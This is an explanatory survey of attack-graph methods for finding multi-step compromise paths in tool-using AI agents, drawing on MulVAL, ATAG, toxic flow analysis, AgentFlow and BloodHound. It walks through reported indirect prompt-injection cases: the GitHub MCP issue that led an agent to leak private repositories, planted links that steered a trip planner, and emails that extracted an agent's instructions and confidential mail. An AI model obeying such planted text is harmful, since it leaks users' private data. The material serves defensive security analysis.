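# Attack graph methods for finding multi-step compromise paths in tool-using AI agents

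## Attack graphs, and how an injected instruction becomes an action

An attack graph is a formal model that shows how an attacker could combine single steps, each perhaps harmless alone, to reach a goal. Network security researchers began developing the method in the late 1990s to find routes an intruder could take from one computer to the next. More recently, some have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a file reader or an email program. An attacker may not need to break into anything to misuse an agent, because text that the agent reads can be enough to trigger a series of tool calls that ends in a leak or a deleted file. Researchers can use an attack graph to list such series in advance and rank them. This discussion covers attacks on agents, not agents that use attack graphs to test other people's networks.

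### Agents, tools and indirect prompt injection

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model chooses a tool, a program runs that tool, and the result goes into the model's input before the model chooses again. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can get into such systems, describes the loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, until the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

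The tools can come from someone other than the agent's developer. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard, and a user can connect several servers at once, such as one for email and another for a code host. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this convenience is the problem with MCP, because it encourages people to mix tools from different makers that do very different things.

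A model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and the text of web pages as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this without talking to the agent, by hiding instructions in content the agent will read. The agent then follows them as if its user had given them. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the attacker tricks the model directly into saying something embarrassing, and warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor rather than their own problem.

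A source is a point where content an attacker can influence enters the agent. A sink is a tool call that can do harm, such as running a command or sending data outside. An email server typically offers both, since reading the inbox is a source and sending a message is a sink.

### The GitHub case

GitHub hosts code in repositories, some public and some private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally file an "issue" (a bug report or request), and anyone can read a "pull request" (a proposed change to the repository's contents). Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how these ordinary features, together with an agent, let an outsider read private files.

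1. The attacker files an issue on the user's public repository. The issue contains instructions for an agent.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues in that repository, a perfectly normal request.
3. The agent fetches the issues through the GitHub MCP server, and the attacker's text enters the model's input.
4. Following that text, the agent reads the user's private repositories.
5. The agent opens a pull request in the public repository and puts into it what it has found.

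Invariant Labs, a security company, staged this with a demonstration account whose public repository held a Pac-Man game. The agent was Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop. The resulting pull request revealed the existence of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

The attack relied on ordinary permissions. GitHub normally lets anyone open an issue on a public repository. The user had connected the MCP server to their own account, so the agent could access their private repositories as well as the public one, and could write to the public one. The user also had to approve the agent's tool calls. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the individual actions.

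The vulnerability comes from the combination of tools. No one had tampered with them, and the server worked as its makers intended. Invariant Labs states that the flaw is not in the server's code and that GitHub cannot fix it by changing that code alone. An auditor who inspected the issue reader, the file reader and the pull request tool separately would have had no reason to reject any of them.

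Invariant Labs published one complete run, which is enough to show that such a route exists. It did not publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test in which an attack achieves its goal, so readers can't tell how often that model would have complied, let alone a later one. The company also sells scanners and guardrails against this kind of attack, and it found the case with its own automated search for what it calls toxic agent flows.

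Steps 1 to 5 form an attack path, a sequence of steps from the attacker's starting point to the goal. Steps 3 to 5 also form a tool chain, an attack path made up of tool calls in which a later call depends on the output of an earlier one. The agent must read the private text before it can publish it, and it would not have looked for that text without the issue.

### Lists drawn up by hand

Practitioners already have quicker ways to spot such risks. The best known is Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out private data. The GitHub server had all three by itself. Willison also lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft,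 beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outward channel. Vendors can't do that for tools that users combine themselves, so Willison advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities.

The trifecta is a very good first check because anyone can apply it in a minute, but it is coarse. Private data is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools, so many useful agents will fail, and the result doesn't show which of an agent's routes to worry about. The trifecta also tests only for data theft, so it can miss attacks that need no private data. In Dehghantanha's example, a coding assistant has web access and a shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer. The assistant downloads a project, finds an instruction planted in the project's description file, and runs a hostile program.

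Dehghantanha's own list is wider. It has five reference paths, which according to the survey capture the majority of observed exploits:

- P1, direct prompt to tool misuse: someone types a crafted request, and the model issues a harmful tool call.
- P2, indirect content to model to tool: the instructions sit in a web page, file or email that the agent fetches, possibly hours or days before they take effect.
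- P3, cross-tool pivot: the attacker abuses one tool to prepare the ground for another, for instance by having code execution write a file that a file reader later picks up.
- P4, index poisoning: the attacker plants content in the document collection that the system searches for its answers, and a later query retrieves it.
- P5, multi-agent hop: a compromised agent passes malicious prompts or forged messages to other agents.

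The GitHub case is clearly a P2. It also resembles P3, because the agent reads the private repository first and then publishes what it read in the pull request. Dehghantanha notes that the partial steps of a P3 look benign in isolation, and that is true of the steps here.

These five are shapes, with no particular tools in them. An agent with forty tools might contain no instance of P3 or several hundred, and the person using the list has to find them by going through the tools in their head. People are bad at this. They find the paths they have read about. A generated attack graph is meant to take over that part of the work: the analyst describes the system and the kinds of step an attacker can take, and a program works out every path that follows. (The description and the kinds of step still come from people, so the gain is in the combining.)

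### Graphs of whole states

In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing define an attack graph as a succinct representation of all paths through a system that end with the intruder's success. They report that red teams (specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf) drew enormous attack graphs by hand at the time.

Attempts to generate attack graphs by computer go back at least to 1998, when Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* proposed building the graph from templates of known attacks, a file describing the network, and a profile of the attacker's abilities. Each node is a stage of the attack, defined by the machines the attacker has reached, the privileges the attacker has on them, and the changes the attacker has made so far. Each edge is a single action by the attacker or by an "unwitting assistant", such as a user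 who starts a program without knowing what is in it. Phillips and Swiler had people in mind, but the term also fits an agent that has read a malicious issue.

Sheyner and colleagues put the idea on a formal footing in 2002. In the version that Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint, an attack graph is a tuple

G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ),

where S is a set of states, τ ⊆ S × S is the set of possible transitions between them, S₀ contains the initial states and Sₛ the states in which the intruder has succeeded. A transition from one state to another stands for one elementary attack, whose preconditions hold in the first state and whose effects hold in the second. To find the graph, Sheyner and colleagues used a model checker, a program that tests whether a model of a system can ever violate a given property. For the GitHub case the property would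 be that no private text ever appears in a public place. An ordinary model checker stops at one violation, and theirs returned all of them. They proved the result exhaustive (every attack possible in the model is in the graph) and succinct (every state in the graph lies on some attack). The words "in the model" carry a good deal of weight there. A tool that the analyst forgot to describe will not turn up in any path.

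A state in this kind of graph is a complete description of the system at one moment. In the GitHub case, it would record whether the malicious issue exists, whether the agent has read it, which private repositories the agent has read, and whether it has opened the pull request. Suppose there are two private repositories, A and B, and the agent can read them in either order. The graph needs four states just to record which ones it has read (neither, only A, only B, or both). With ten repositories, it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Most of these states exist only because the agent can do unrelated things in different orders, and this is a main reason why graphs of whole states quickly become too large for a computer to handle.

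### Graphs of single conditions

Alternatively, each node can stand for one condition, such as "the agent has read repository A", so ten repositories need ten nodes. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) uses a graph of causes instead of snapshots, and describes the change as one from showing "how the attack can happen" to showing "why the attack can happen".

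It grew out of Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, which introduced an analyzer for computer networks that many later researchers adopted. MulVAL works with facts and interaction rules, both in a simple logical language called Datalog. A fact is a statement about the system. An interaction rule is a logical rule stating which conditions together make an attack step possible. In this notation the last step of the GitHub case might look like this (the names are only illustrative):

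```
published(Data) :-
    injected(Agent),
    hasRead(Agent, Data),
    canWrite(Agent, Place),
    public(Place).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and words with a capital letter are variables. So data is published if the agent is under the influence of an injection, the agent has read the data, the agent can write to some place, and that place is public. The last two conditions come from the configuration. For example, `public(pacman)` is true of the demonstration account. Ou and colleagues call such statements primitive facts. The first two are derived facts, which the program works out from other rules. For example, the agent counts as injected if it reads a place where the attacker can write.

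In the graph, each application of a rule becomes an AND node because all four conditions must hold at once, which makes them a conjunctive precondition. If the agent did not have permission to write to the public repository, this step would fail. A derived fact is an OR node because any one way of deriving it is enough. In the GitHub case, the agent was injected because it read an issue. If the user had also connected a mailbox, a malicious email could have injected the agent instead, and the node for the injected agent would have two branches. Barring strangers from filing issues would then have cut only one of them.

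The formal definition of Ou and colleagues follows from this. A logical attack graph is a tuple (Nᵣ, Nₚ, N_d, E, L, G), in which Nᵣ is the set of rule applications, Nₚ the primitive facts, N_d the derived facts, E the edges, L the labels and G, one of the derived facts, the attacker's goal. Edges run only from a derived fact to a rule application that yields it, and from a rule application to the facts it needs. They therefore point backward, from the goal toward its causes. If a rule application has the parent P and the children C, then

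⋀L(C) ⇒ L(P)

must be an instance of the rule in question: the children's statements, taken together, imply the parent's. To extract one attack, an analyst starts at the goal, picks one branch at every OR node and keeps all branches at every AND node. What comes out is strictly speaking a small tree. It becomes a path once the analyst puts the steps in an order that respects the dependencies.

MulVAL's rules described general methods of attack, while scanners supplied the facts about each machine, so the rules did not need rewriting each time someone reported a new software flaw. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL found a violation of the security policy, which the administrators then dealt with.

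### Monotonicity

Graphs of single conditions usually assume monotonicity, which means that the attacker never loses a capability after gaining it. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik introduced this assumption in 2002. In the GitHub case, the agent still has the private text after reading it and can still open a pull request. Under this assumption, the program never has to backtrack. It marks each condition as reached, never removes a mark, and stops when it can add no more, which keeps the running time bounded.

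*An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) describes the drawbacks of this model. The model cannot represent a step that destroys another step's precondition, which rules out some attacks that knock a service offline. When such a step is part of a longer attack, the analyst has to leave it out. The graph may also lose track of changes the intruder made, such as installing a new password, that an investigator might later need to know about.

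For agents, defenses may be the more common reason that a capability disappears partway through an attack path. One remedy Invariant Labs proposes for the GitHub problem is a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Under that rule, an agent that reads the public issue loses access to the private repository. A monotonic graph that lists both permissions as facts would still report the attack, wrongly. Ou and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that nearly every attack, monotonic or not, stems from the system's configuration, so an analyst can state its preconditions in terms of the configuration and ignore the detailed sequence of events. Here, the analyst would add "no one-repository rule is in force" to the preconditions, which works if they know about the rule and remember to include it.

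The illustrative rule above makes a larger simplification by treating any agent that has read hostile text as under the attacker's control. Real models do not always obey injected instructions. Willison says only that there is "a very good chance" they will, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Still, Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A graph built on that advice is an over-approximation because it includes every step the system permits, whether or not the model would take it. It will contain false alarms, but the hope is that it leaves out little that matters.

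*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack-graph tool MulVAL with facts and rules for applications built from several language-model agents, and generated graphs for a trip planner and an automatic email responder. The new facts describe the agents, the tools each can call, the channels through which they pass data to one another, and the outside services they interact with, whereas MulVAL's original facts described hosts, ports and software flaws.

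## Describing an agent's tools, files and credentials as a graph

MulVAL's users could get their facts from scanners, but ATAG has no source as well established for the facts it needs about agents. The analyst first has to choose what the nodes stand for, what an edge means, and where to check whether an edge exists. A mistake here is hard to notice later, because a path with a missing edge doesn't appear in the results.

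### Edges that a call graph misses

Programmers have long drawn ordinary software as a call graph. Each node is a function, and an edge runs from one function to another if the first calls the second. This works fairly well because a programmer wrote every call in advance.

A call graph of the GitHub case would show three unconnected functions, because the ones that fetch issues, read private files and open pull requests don't call one another. Only the model connects them. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) explains that the model picks both the tool and its arguments while the agent is running, so the sequence of calls can differ between runs even when the inputs are similar.

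Some developers avoid this by fixing the order themselves. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes workflows whose nodes are steps, such as agents, tools, routers that select a branch, and human checkpoints that pause for approval. The edges pass data and control between steps. A program can extract this graph from the source code because the developer defined it there. The agents inside the steps are still unpredictable, but they can't jump to a step without an edge leading to it. An agent that organizes its work through free-form prompting has no such structure and may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

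Data also moves between tools without any function call. A tool's result goes into the conversation, where it can influence every later choice the model makes. Agents with long-term memory can carry text from one session into another. Files are a third channel. According to *MalTool* (2026), an agent's memory, its document collection and the user's credentials are often stored in the device's ordinary file system, with passwords and keys commonly in a file named `.env`. A tool that can read any file can therefore read all of these, even if its description mentions only "files". An analyst who gives memory and credentials their own nodes must also connect the file reader to them.

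### Where the edges come from

The simplest approach is to draw an edge from every tool to every other tool. This is the natural over-approximation because the agent's loop lets it call tools in any order. With 40 tools, it gives 1,560 edges, most of which are of no interest.

Other designs keep only the pairs in which one tool's output can serve as the next tool's input. *AgentRaft* (2026), a system for detecting agents that expose more data than they should, first compares function signatures (the declared inputs and outputs of each tool) to discard pairs that cannot pass data, then uses a language model to check the rest. *Firefly* (2026) also uses a language model, and gives it the tools' descriptions as well as their declared inputs. Matching types alone is too coarse, because two tools may both handle text but for unrelated purposes. Firefly's graph has about 83,000 edges, within and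 across servers, and an average of 88 successors per tool. That implies roughly 940 tools, each connected on average to about a tenth of the others. The language model assigned medium or high confidence to about 64,000 of the edges.

*Firefly* was designed to generate realistic multi-step tasks, so an edge in its graph should mean that two tools work well together. That is a poor test of whether an attacker can get from one tool to the other. Suppose an agent can read a weather site and delete calendar entries. A language model would probably reject this pair, because a forecast isn't useful input for a calendar tool. But a malicious sentence on the weather site could still make the agent delete the entries. The GitHub case has both kinds of link. The pull request contains text from the private repository, which is an ordinary data dependency, while the issue only had to influence the agent's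 decision to open that repository.

Edges can also come from observing the agent as it runs. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph with two layers. The static layer holds the models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The run-time layer holds goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions, and further edges link each action to the tool it used or the memory it read. The researchers built such graphs from live executions of the OpenClaw agent and used them to reconstruct four staged attack scenarios, including one in which poisoned memory carried over from an earlier session. The run-time layer helps explain why an event happened, whereas a log entry for a deleted file looks the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document prompted it.

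Edges from real runs are much better grounded than edges a language model infers from two descriptions, but they don't show routes that no run has taken yet. The method is therefore better suited to explaining an incident than to listing possible paths beforehand.

### Toxic flow analysis

Two months after the GitHub case, Invariant Labs (2025) presented toxic flow analysis, a method for finding dangerous tool chains before anyone exploits them. It assumes that an agent may use any combination of its tools. The security company Snyk had acquired Invariant Labs the month before, and Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the method in two steps. The first step builds a flow graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools, and labels each tool with how far to trust its content, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. The second step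 identifies and scores the sequences that would break security.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines four labels for tools, and one tool can carry several. An untrusted content tool returns text that an attacker may have written. A private data tool exposes the user's data to the agent. A public sink tool can pass information to the attacker, for instance by writing to a public repository. A destructive tool can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money. The first three labels together make a "data leak toxic flow", while an untrusted content tool and a destructive tool make a "destructive toxic flow".

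In this notation, the GitHub case looks roughly as follows (the tool names are illustrative):

```
read_issues         untrusted content
read_file           untrusted content, private data
open_pull_request   public sink

data leak:  read_issues -> read_file -> open_pull_request
```

`read_file` has two labels because it can open either a stranger's public repository or the user's private one. The labels apply to the whole tool, regardless of which repository the agent names when calling it. This lets an auditor label a tool once and reuse the labels for every customer, but it loses detail. For example, a rule limiting each session to one repository would not change the labels, so the warning would remain.

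The data-leak rule is essentially Willison's lethal trifecta with the tool names filled in. This improves on applying the trifecta by hand, and the destructive rule covers attacks that the trifecta misses. But neither rule checks whether one tool's output could plausibly lead to the next call, so every agent with the right labels gets a warning.

Few details of the scoring are public. Invariant Labs says that the method scores flows but doesn't explain how. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* lists factors a score can take into account: the classification of the data, the ease of exploitation, the breadth of access and the nature of the sink. It gives no weights or formula, and the *Issue Code Reference* contains no numerical scores, so an outsider who has the labels can reproduce the detection but not the ranking.

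The labels are also hard to check. Invariant Labs released the method as part of a scanner now called Agent Scan. Snyk says the scanner reads the agents' configuration files, connects to the MCP servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. This may require running a command from a configuration file to start a server, so Snyk recommends a sandbox for untrusted configurations. The scanner then sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk's service for part of the analysis. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), AI classifiers help to label the tools, and the scanner uses the resulting dataset. Neither company gives an error rate for the labels in these accounts.

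Snyk Labs also reports an attack that the scanner would have missed. In August 2025 a researcher at Zenity Labs, another security company, showed that a malicious ticket in Jira, a system for tracking support requests, could make the coding agent Cursor leak credentials. The ticket came in through an MCP server, but the attack relied on tools built into Cursor. The two rules could describe the attack, but the scanner covered only servers that the user had installed, so the graph had no nodes for the built-in tools. Snyk Labs then added these tools.

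The software consultancy Thoughtworks put toxic flow analysis in its "Assess" category in November 2025 (*Toxic flow analysis for AI*, 2025). It kept the method there in April 2026 while strongly encouraging teams that work with agents to use it. This is an outside recommendation from practitioners and includes no test results.

### The Agent Dependency Graph

Auditors sometimes have only tool descriptions to work from, but an agent's source code, when available, contains much more. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) analyzes "agent programs", which developers write in Python using a framework such as LangGraph, CrewAI or the OpenAI Agents SDK. The developer declares an agent, its tools and its memory in a few lines, and the framework determines the calls. An ordinary code analyzer can parse those lines but doesn't model how the framework interprets them, so AgentFlow adds rules for 143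 such constructs in five frameworks.

The result is an Agent Dependency Graph. It has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and packaged skills), memory states, and control policies such as a requirement for human approval. Three sets of edges connect the same nodes:

- Component edges, which have no direction, record what belongs to what. They link an agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory, and a policy to the agent or tool it governs.
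- Control-flow edges run from an agent to a tool it may call or to another agent it may hand over to. If a policy guards the transfer, the edge passes through the policy's node.
- Data-flow edges run from prompts to agents, from agents to tools (the arguments of a call) and back (the results), between agents (messages), and between agents and memory in both directions (writes and reads).

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a program in which two agents share a stored session. A research agent can search the web and hand over to an operations agent, which can send email if a person approves. The search function never calls the email function in the code, but AgentFlow turns the declared handover into a control-flow edge between the agents, and the session into a data path from the research agent through memory to the operations agent. The resulting graph is an over-approximation, so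 it may include paths that never occur when the program runs.

To find risks, Wang and colleagues search the graph for triples of a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c*. In slightly condensed form, the query is

P2T = {(p, a, c) : p ⇝data a, a ⇝ctrl c, (a, c) ∈ E_arg}.

The first condition requires a path of one or more data-flow edges from the prompt to the agent, so that the prompt can influence the agent. The second requires a path of control-flow edges from the agent to the tool, so that the framework permits the call. The third requires an edge that carries arguments from that agent to that tool. Without this edge, the prompt might lead to a call but could not affect what the call does.

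The published query starts at prompts, which seriously limits its use for indirect prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a web page or a GitHub issue arrives as a tool's result. The graph does have edges for tool results, and in the example they would connect a malicious search result to the research agent and eventually to the email tool.

The query also doesn't distinguish guarded tools from unguarded ones. A control-flow path still counts if it passes through an approval node, so the query as written would accept the email tool in the example. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does account for guardrails. Its graph also starts from the agent's components and the dependencies between them. It then attaches known weaknesses to the components and adds each guardrail as a constraint that specifies the protected component, the mechanism and the rule it applies. Any path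 through that component includes the constraint, so the analyst can see what an attacker would have to satisfy or bypass.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 GitHub projects. It found prompt-to-tool risks in 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 separate findings. The most common harmful effect was sending data outside (129 projects), followed by file access (74), database queries (42) and running commands or code (41), and some projects had more than one. The median analysis took about 14 seconds.

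Two of the researchers then read the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be correct. In 25 of the 27 errors, the path was valid but AgentFlow had wrongly classed the tool it led to as dangerous. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. The graph's edges were therefore right in 98 of the 100 cases. Some of the 25 might not count as errors in an audit for injection, because reading a file does no damage by itself but reading private data is the middle step of the GitHub attack.

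They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had reported nothing, and found that it had missed a risk in nine of them. If unreported agents with powerful tools greatly outnumber the reported ones, AgentFlow could miss more risks than it found, so this result does not mean that it finds 91% of all risks. The misses came mainly from custom wrappers around commands or tools, and from tools that the program attaches while running.

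AgentFlow also handles only Python and the five frameworks, and its rules for them need updating as they change. It doesn't analyze the tools' own code. Wang and colleagues also exclude finished agent products, such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents that people assemble without programming. An auditor could not have used AgentFlow on the GitHub case, which ran in Claude Desktop.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) addresses the problem of misjudged tools by building a small graph around each sensitive operation in the code. The graph records the operation, its possible effect, where the input comes from, whether the input crosses from a less trusted context, and which checks might restrict it. Many edges have names such as "may_guard" because a check that appears in the code may not be effective.

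Cui's analyzer found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 code repositories. It traced an input to about 41% of them and found a possible guard for about 13%. It traced an input to 84% of the operations that write files but only 11% of the calls to external tools, which include calls to MCP servers. It recovered no information about privileges. Cui states that the method doesn't infer which identity an agent will run under, what permissions that identity already has, or what the system will authorize at run time. Source code often can't answer these questions, because an administrator may decide them when installing the agent.

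### Identity attack graphs

Security teams already use graphs to answer such questions about people. In an identity attack graph, the nodes are accounts, groups, machines, roles and the resources they can reach, and an edge means whoever controls one node can gain control of or access to the next. BloodHound is a well-known tool for building these graphs. In *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, Kohler (2026) says the commercial edition, BloodHound Enterprise, covers Microsoft's Active Directory and Entra ID, the login service Okta, GitHub, Jamf (which manages Apple computers) and now Amazon Web Services. Kohler is chief product officer of SpecterOps, which sells the product, so this is a vendor's description.

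Kohler's example shows how permissions that look acceptable individually can combine into a path. No single policy gives an automated account in a company's development environment access to production, the live systems that customers use. But the account can modify a small program that runs under a more privileged role. That role can assume another role in a second account, and the second role can access production.

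Agents add a step in which the identity changes. In July 2026, SpecterOps announced an extension for agents in Microsoft Entra, the family of services with which many organizations manage their accounts. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, explains it for the company. A central relationship is "acts as". Suppose an employee with few permissions may use an agent that a colleague built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. If the colleague set it up with their own credentials, the agent reaches files and cloud resources as the colleague, and the employee's own permissions no longer matter. The graph would contain the path

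employee → agent → colleague's account → sensitive resource.

Shamir describes a more extreme version in which the agent is public, so anyone with the link can act through the colleague's account. A person who can edit the agent has even more power, because they also control what it does. Agents can also start automated workflows in Power Automate, another Microsoft product, and these may run under different credentials.

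The extension also covers agent identity blueprints, which Microsoft defines as templates for creating agent identities, the accounts for individual agents. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), independent research from Datadog Security Labs, explains that an administrator can place login credentials only on the blueprint, and that these credentials authenticate every identity created from it. Whoever takes over the blueprint can therefore act as all of those identities. A tenant (an organization's own instance of Entra) can have up to 250 agent identities, and one blueprint can serve several tenants. Agent identities may also inherit permissions that aren't shown on the identity itself, so reviewing agents one at a time would miss part of their access. In the attack graph, a blueprint has an edge to each of its identities, and each identity leads to its permissions in Entra and the cloud.

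Unlike AgentFlow, SpecterOps leaves out edges it is unsure about. According to Shamir, the extension draws an "acts as" edge only after confirming that the agent uses credentials other than those of the person invoking it. It omits several other relationships, including who shares a connection to an outside service and who has permission only to run a workflow, until SpecterOps can collect and validate them reliably. This should reduce false alarms, but an auditor can't treat a missing path as evidence of safety. The extension was still in preview when it was announced, and neither Shamir nor Kohler reports a test of its accuracy.

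It also barely covers injection itself. Shamir's list of modeled relationships includes who may invoke, own or administer an agent, but not who can write to the documents, tickets or web pages the agent reads. The attacker in the GitHub case had no permission to use the victim's agent and didn't need any. An "acts as" edge from the agent to the victim's account would show why the agent could open the private repositories, but the graph would still lack a path from the attacker to the agent.

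### What each graph leaves out

The table compares the three designs on five things an attack path may depend on. It refers to the published rules for toxic flows, the published query for the Agent Dependency Graph, and Shamir's list of what the Entra extension currently models.

| | Toxic flow analysis | Agent Dependency Graph | BloodHound's Entra agent extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Labels on tools that read or delete them | Effects of tools; no nodes for files | Cloud resources that an identity can reach |
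| Memory | No separate label | Nodes, with edges for reads and writes | Not listed |
| Credentials | Not in the flow rules | No node type | Main subject |
| Links between servers | Any tool can follow any other | Through an agent, if the code declares the servers | Links between agents, workflows and accounts; MCP servers not listed |
| Human approval | Not in the flow rules | Nodes, but the query passes through them | Not listed |

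Files are probably the omission that causes auditors the most trouble. If one agent has a tool that writes files and another tool that reads them, the first two designs can still connect the tools, because the agent may call one after the other. But these designs don't connect two agents that share only a disk. If one agent saves a web page and the other opens it the next day, no tool label or declared memory object links them. An analyst who knows about the shared folder can add it by hand.

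Approval is also difficult to model because it can depend on a user's settings. AgentFlow can read an approval requirement that a developer wrote into the code. But a user's choice of "Always Allow" in Claude Desktop is in neither the source code nor the tool descriptions, and the user can change it after the audit.

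## Deriving attack paths from logical rules

A graph of tools and accounts shows how an agent's parts connect, but many connections are harmless, so a program also needs interaction rules to derive attack paths. ATAG, the extension of MulVAL that Gandhi and colleagues published in June 2025, provides these rules for multi-agent applications.

### Facts about agents and their models

ATAG has six kinds of fact for the structure of an application:

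- `inputAgent` and `outputAgent` mark the agents that receive the user's request and produce the final answer or action.
- `hacl` means that one agent passes data directly to another.
- `dataFlow` means that two agents exchange data through something they share.
- `externalInteraction` means that an agent exchanges data with an outside service, such as a website or a mail server.
- `execCode` lists the tools an agent has.

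Two of these names have different meanings in MulVAL. There, `hacl` is a permitted network connection, and `execCode` means that the attacker can run any code on a machine. ATAG's `execCode` means only that an agent has a certain tool.

Three more kinds of fact describe weaknesses. `llmEngine` identifies the model an agent runs on, `vulExists` marks a model as vulnerable to a particular attack, and `missingGuardrail` marks an agent as lacking a particular protection, such as an input filter. `missingGuardrail` represents an absence as a fact, presumably because a plain Datalog rule can check that a fact is present but not that it is absent. As a result, if an analyst forgets to record a missing filter, the agent looks protected.

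Gandhi and colleagues found no standard list of language model weaknesses to supply the `vulExists` facts, so they started one. At publication it held 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three earlier papers and their own experiments. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the type of tool involved, the severity and, where known, the attack success rate. One record covers an attack through a poisoned file in a document collection, which succeeded 64% of the time against Llama3-Instruct-8B. Another covers an attack that makes GPT-4o-mini disclose its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Gandhi and colleagues carried out that attack themselves, but the record lists its success rate as "NA".

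The 44 records cover 37 versions, so at least 30 versions have only one record. A model without a matching record gets no `vulExists` fact, so the rules that need one cannot apply and the program reports no path. A new model that nobody has attacked yet would therefore look safe. Dehghantanha advises assuming that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which would mean treating the new model as vulnerable.

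### The trip planner, step by step

Gandhi and colleagues' first test application plans trips. A city selection agent extracts the destination, dates and interests from the user's request. A travel research agent then gathers information from the web, and an itinerary agent writes the plan. All three run on GPT-4o-mini.

In the attack, an instruction inserted into the user's request sends the research agent to a website the attacker controls. Hidden text on the site recommends a place the attacker chose, and the finished itinerary directs the traveler there. Gandhi and colleagues don't explain how the attacker gets text into someone else's request.

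The description of the application comes to 13 facts, and three rules apply to them. With some arguments left out, the first rule is:

```
vulnerableToPromptInjection(Agent) :-
    inputAgent(Agent),
    llmEngine(Agent, LLM),
    vulExists(LLM, maliciousLinkInjection),
    missingGuardrail(Agent, inputSanitization).
```

MulVAL then derives the attack in three steps.

1. The city selection agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. It receives the user's request and has no input filter, and its model has a known weakness to malicious links.
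2. The research agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency", which means that an attacker can make it do more than its job. This requires the result of step 1, a link from the first agent to this one, a second known weakness in the model, and a connection to the internet.
3. The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation, the final goal. This requires the result of step 2, a link from the research agent, a third known weakness, and the fact that this agent produces the final output.

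The resulting graph has 18 nodes: 12 facts, three rule applications and three derived facts. Each derived fact follows from only one rule, so the attacker has no alternative routes, and removing any of the 12 facts breaks the path. The simplest change would be to add an input filter to the first agent. But the model treats a filter as either present or missing, so it can't represent one that catches half of the attacks.

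### Listing and scoring the paths

An attack step in ATAG pairs a rule application with the goal it yields. The program first finds every rule application that depends only on facts and starts a path at each one. It then looks for rule applications that use the last goal of a path. It copies the path and adds the new step for each one, then deletes the shorter original. A path is complete when no rule uses its last goal.

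The scores build up along the way. A weakness has its attack success rate as its score, and a goal reached earlier keeps the score it got then. A rule application multiplies its incoming scores. Each rule also has a score of its own, which the program reads from a file. For a goal G that follows from a rule R with the incoming scores s(x₁) to s(xₖ),

s(G) = w(R) · s(x₁) · s(x₂) · … · s(xₖ),

where w(R) is the rule's own score. If several rules yield the same goal, the goal takes the highest-scoring one. (It is unclear whether "highest" refers to w(R) or to the whole product, but no goal in either test application has two rules.) The score of the final goal is the score of the path.

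Suppose that the three weaknesses in the trip planner had success rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and that each rule's own score were 1. These numbers are only illustrative. The path would then score as follows:

| Goal | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Excessive agency | 0.80 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Misinformation | 0.40 × 0.6 | 0.24 |

Gandhi and colleagues print no computed score for either application, so readers can't compare the method's numbers with how often the attacks worked.

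The second application, an automatic email responder, reveals some problems with this procedure. An orchestrator agent delegates work to four others, which fetch emails, categorize them, prioritize them and draft replies. The attacker first sends an email that makes the categorizer disclose its instructions, and the drafter sends them back in a reply. A second email makes the drafter search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts.

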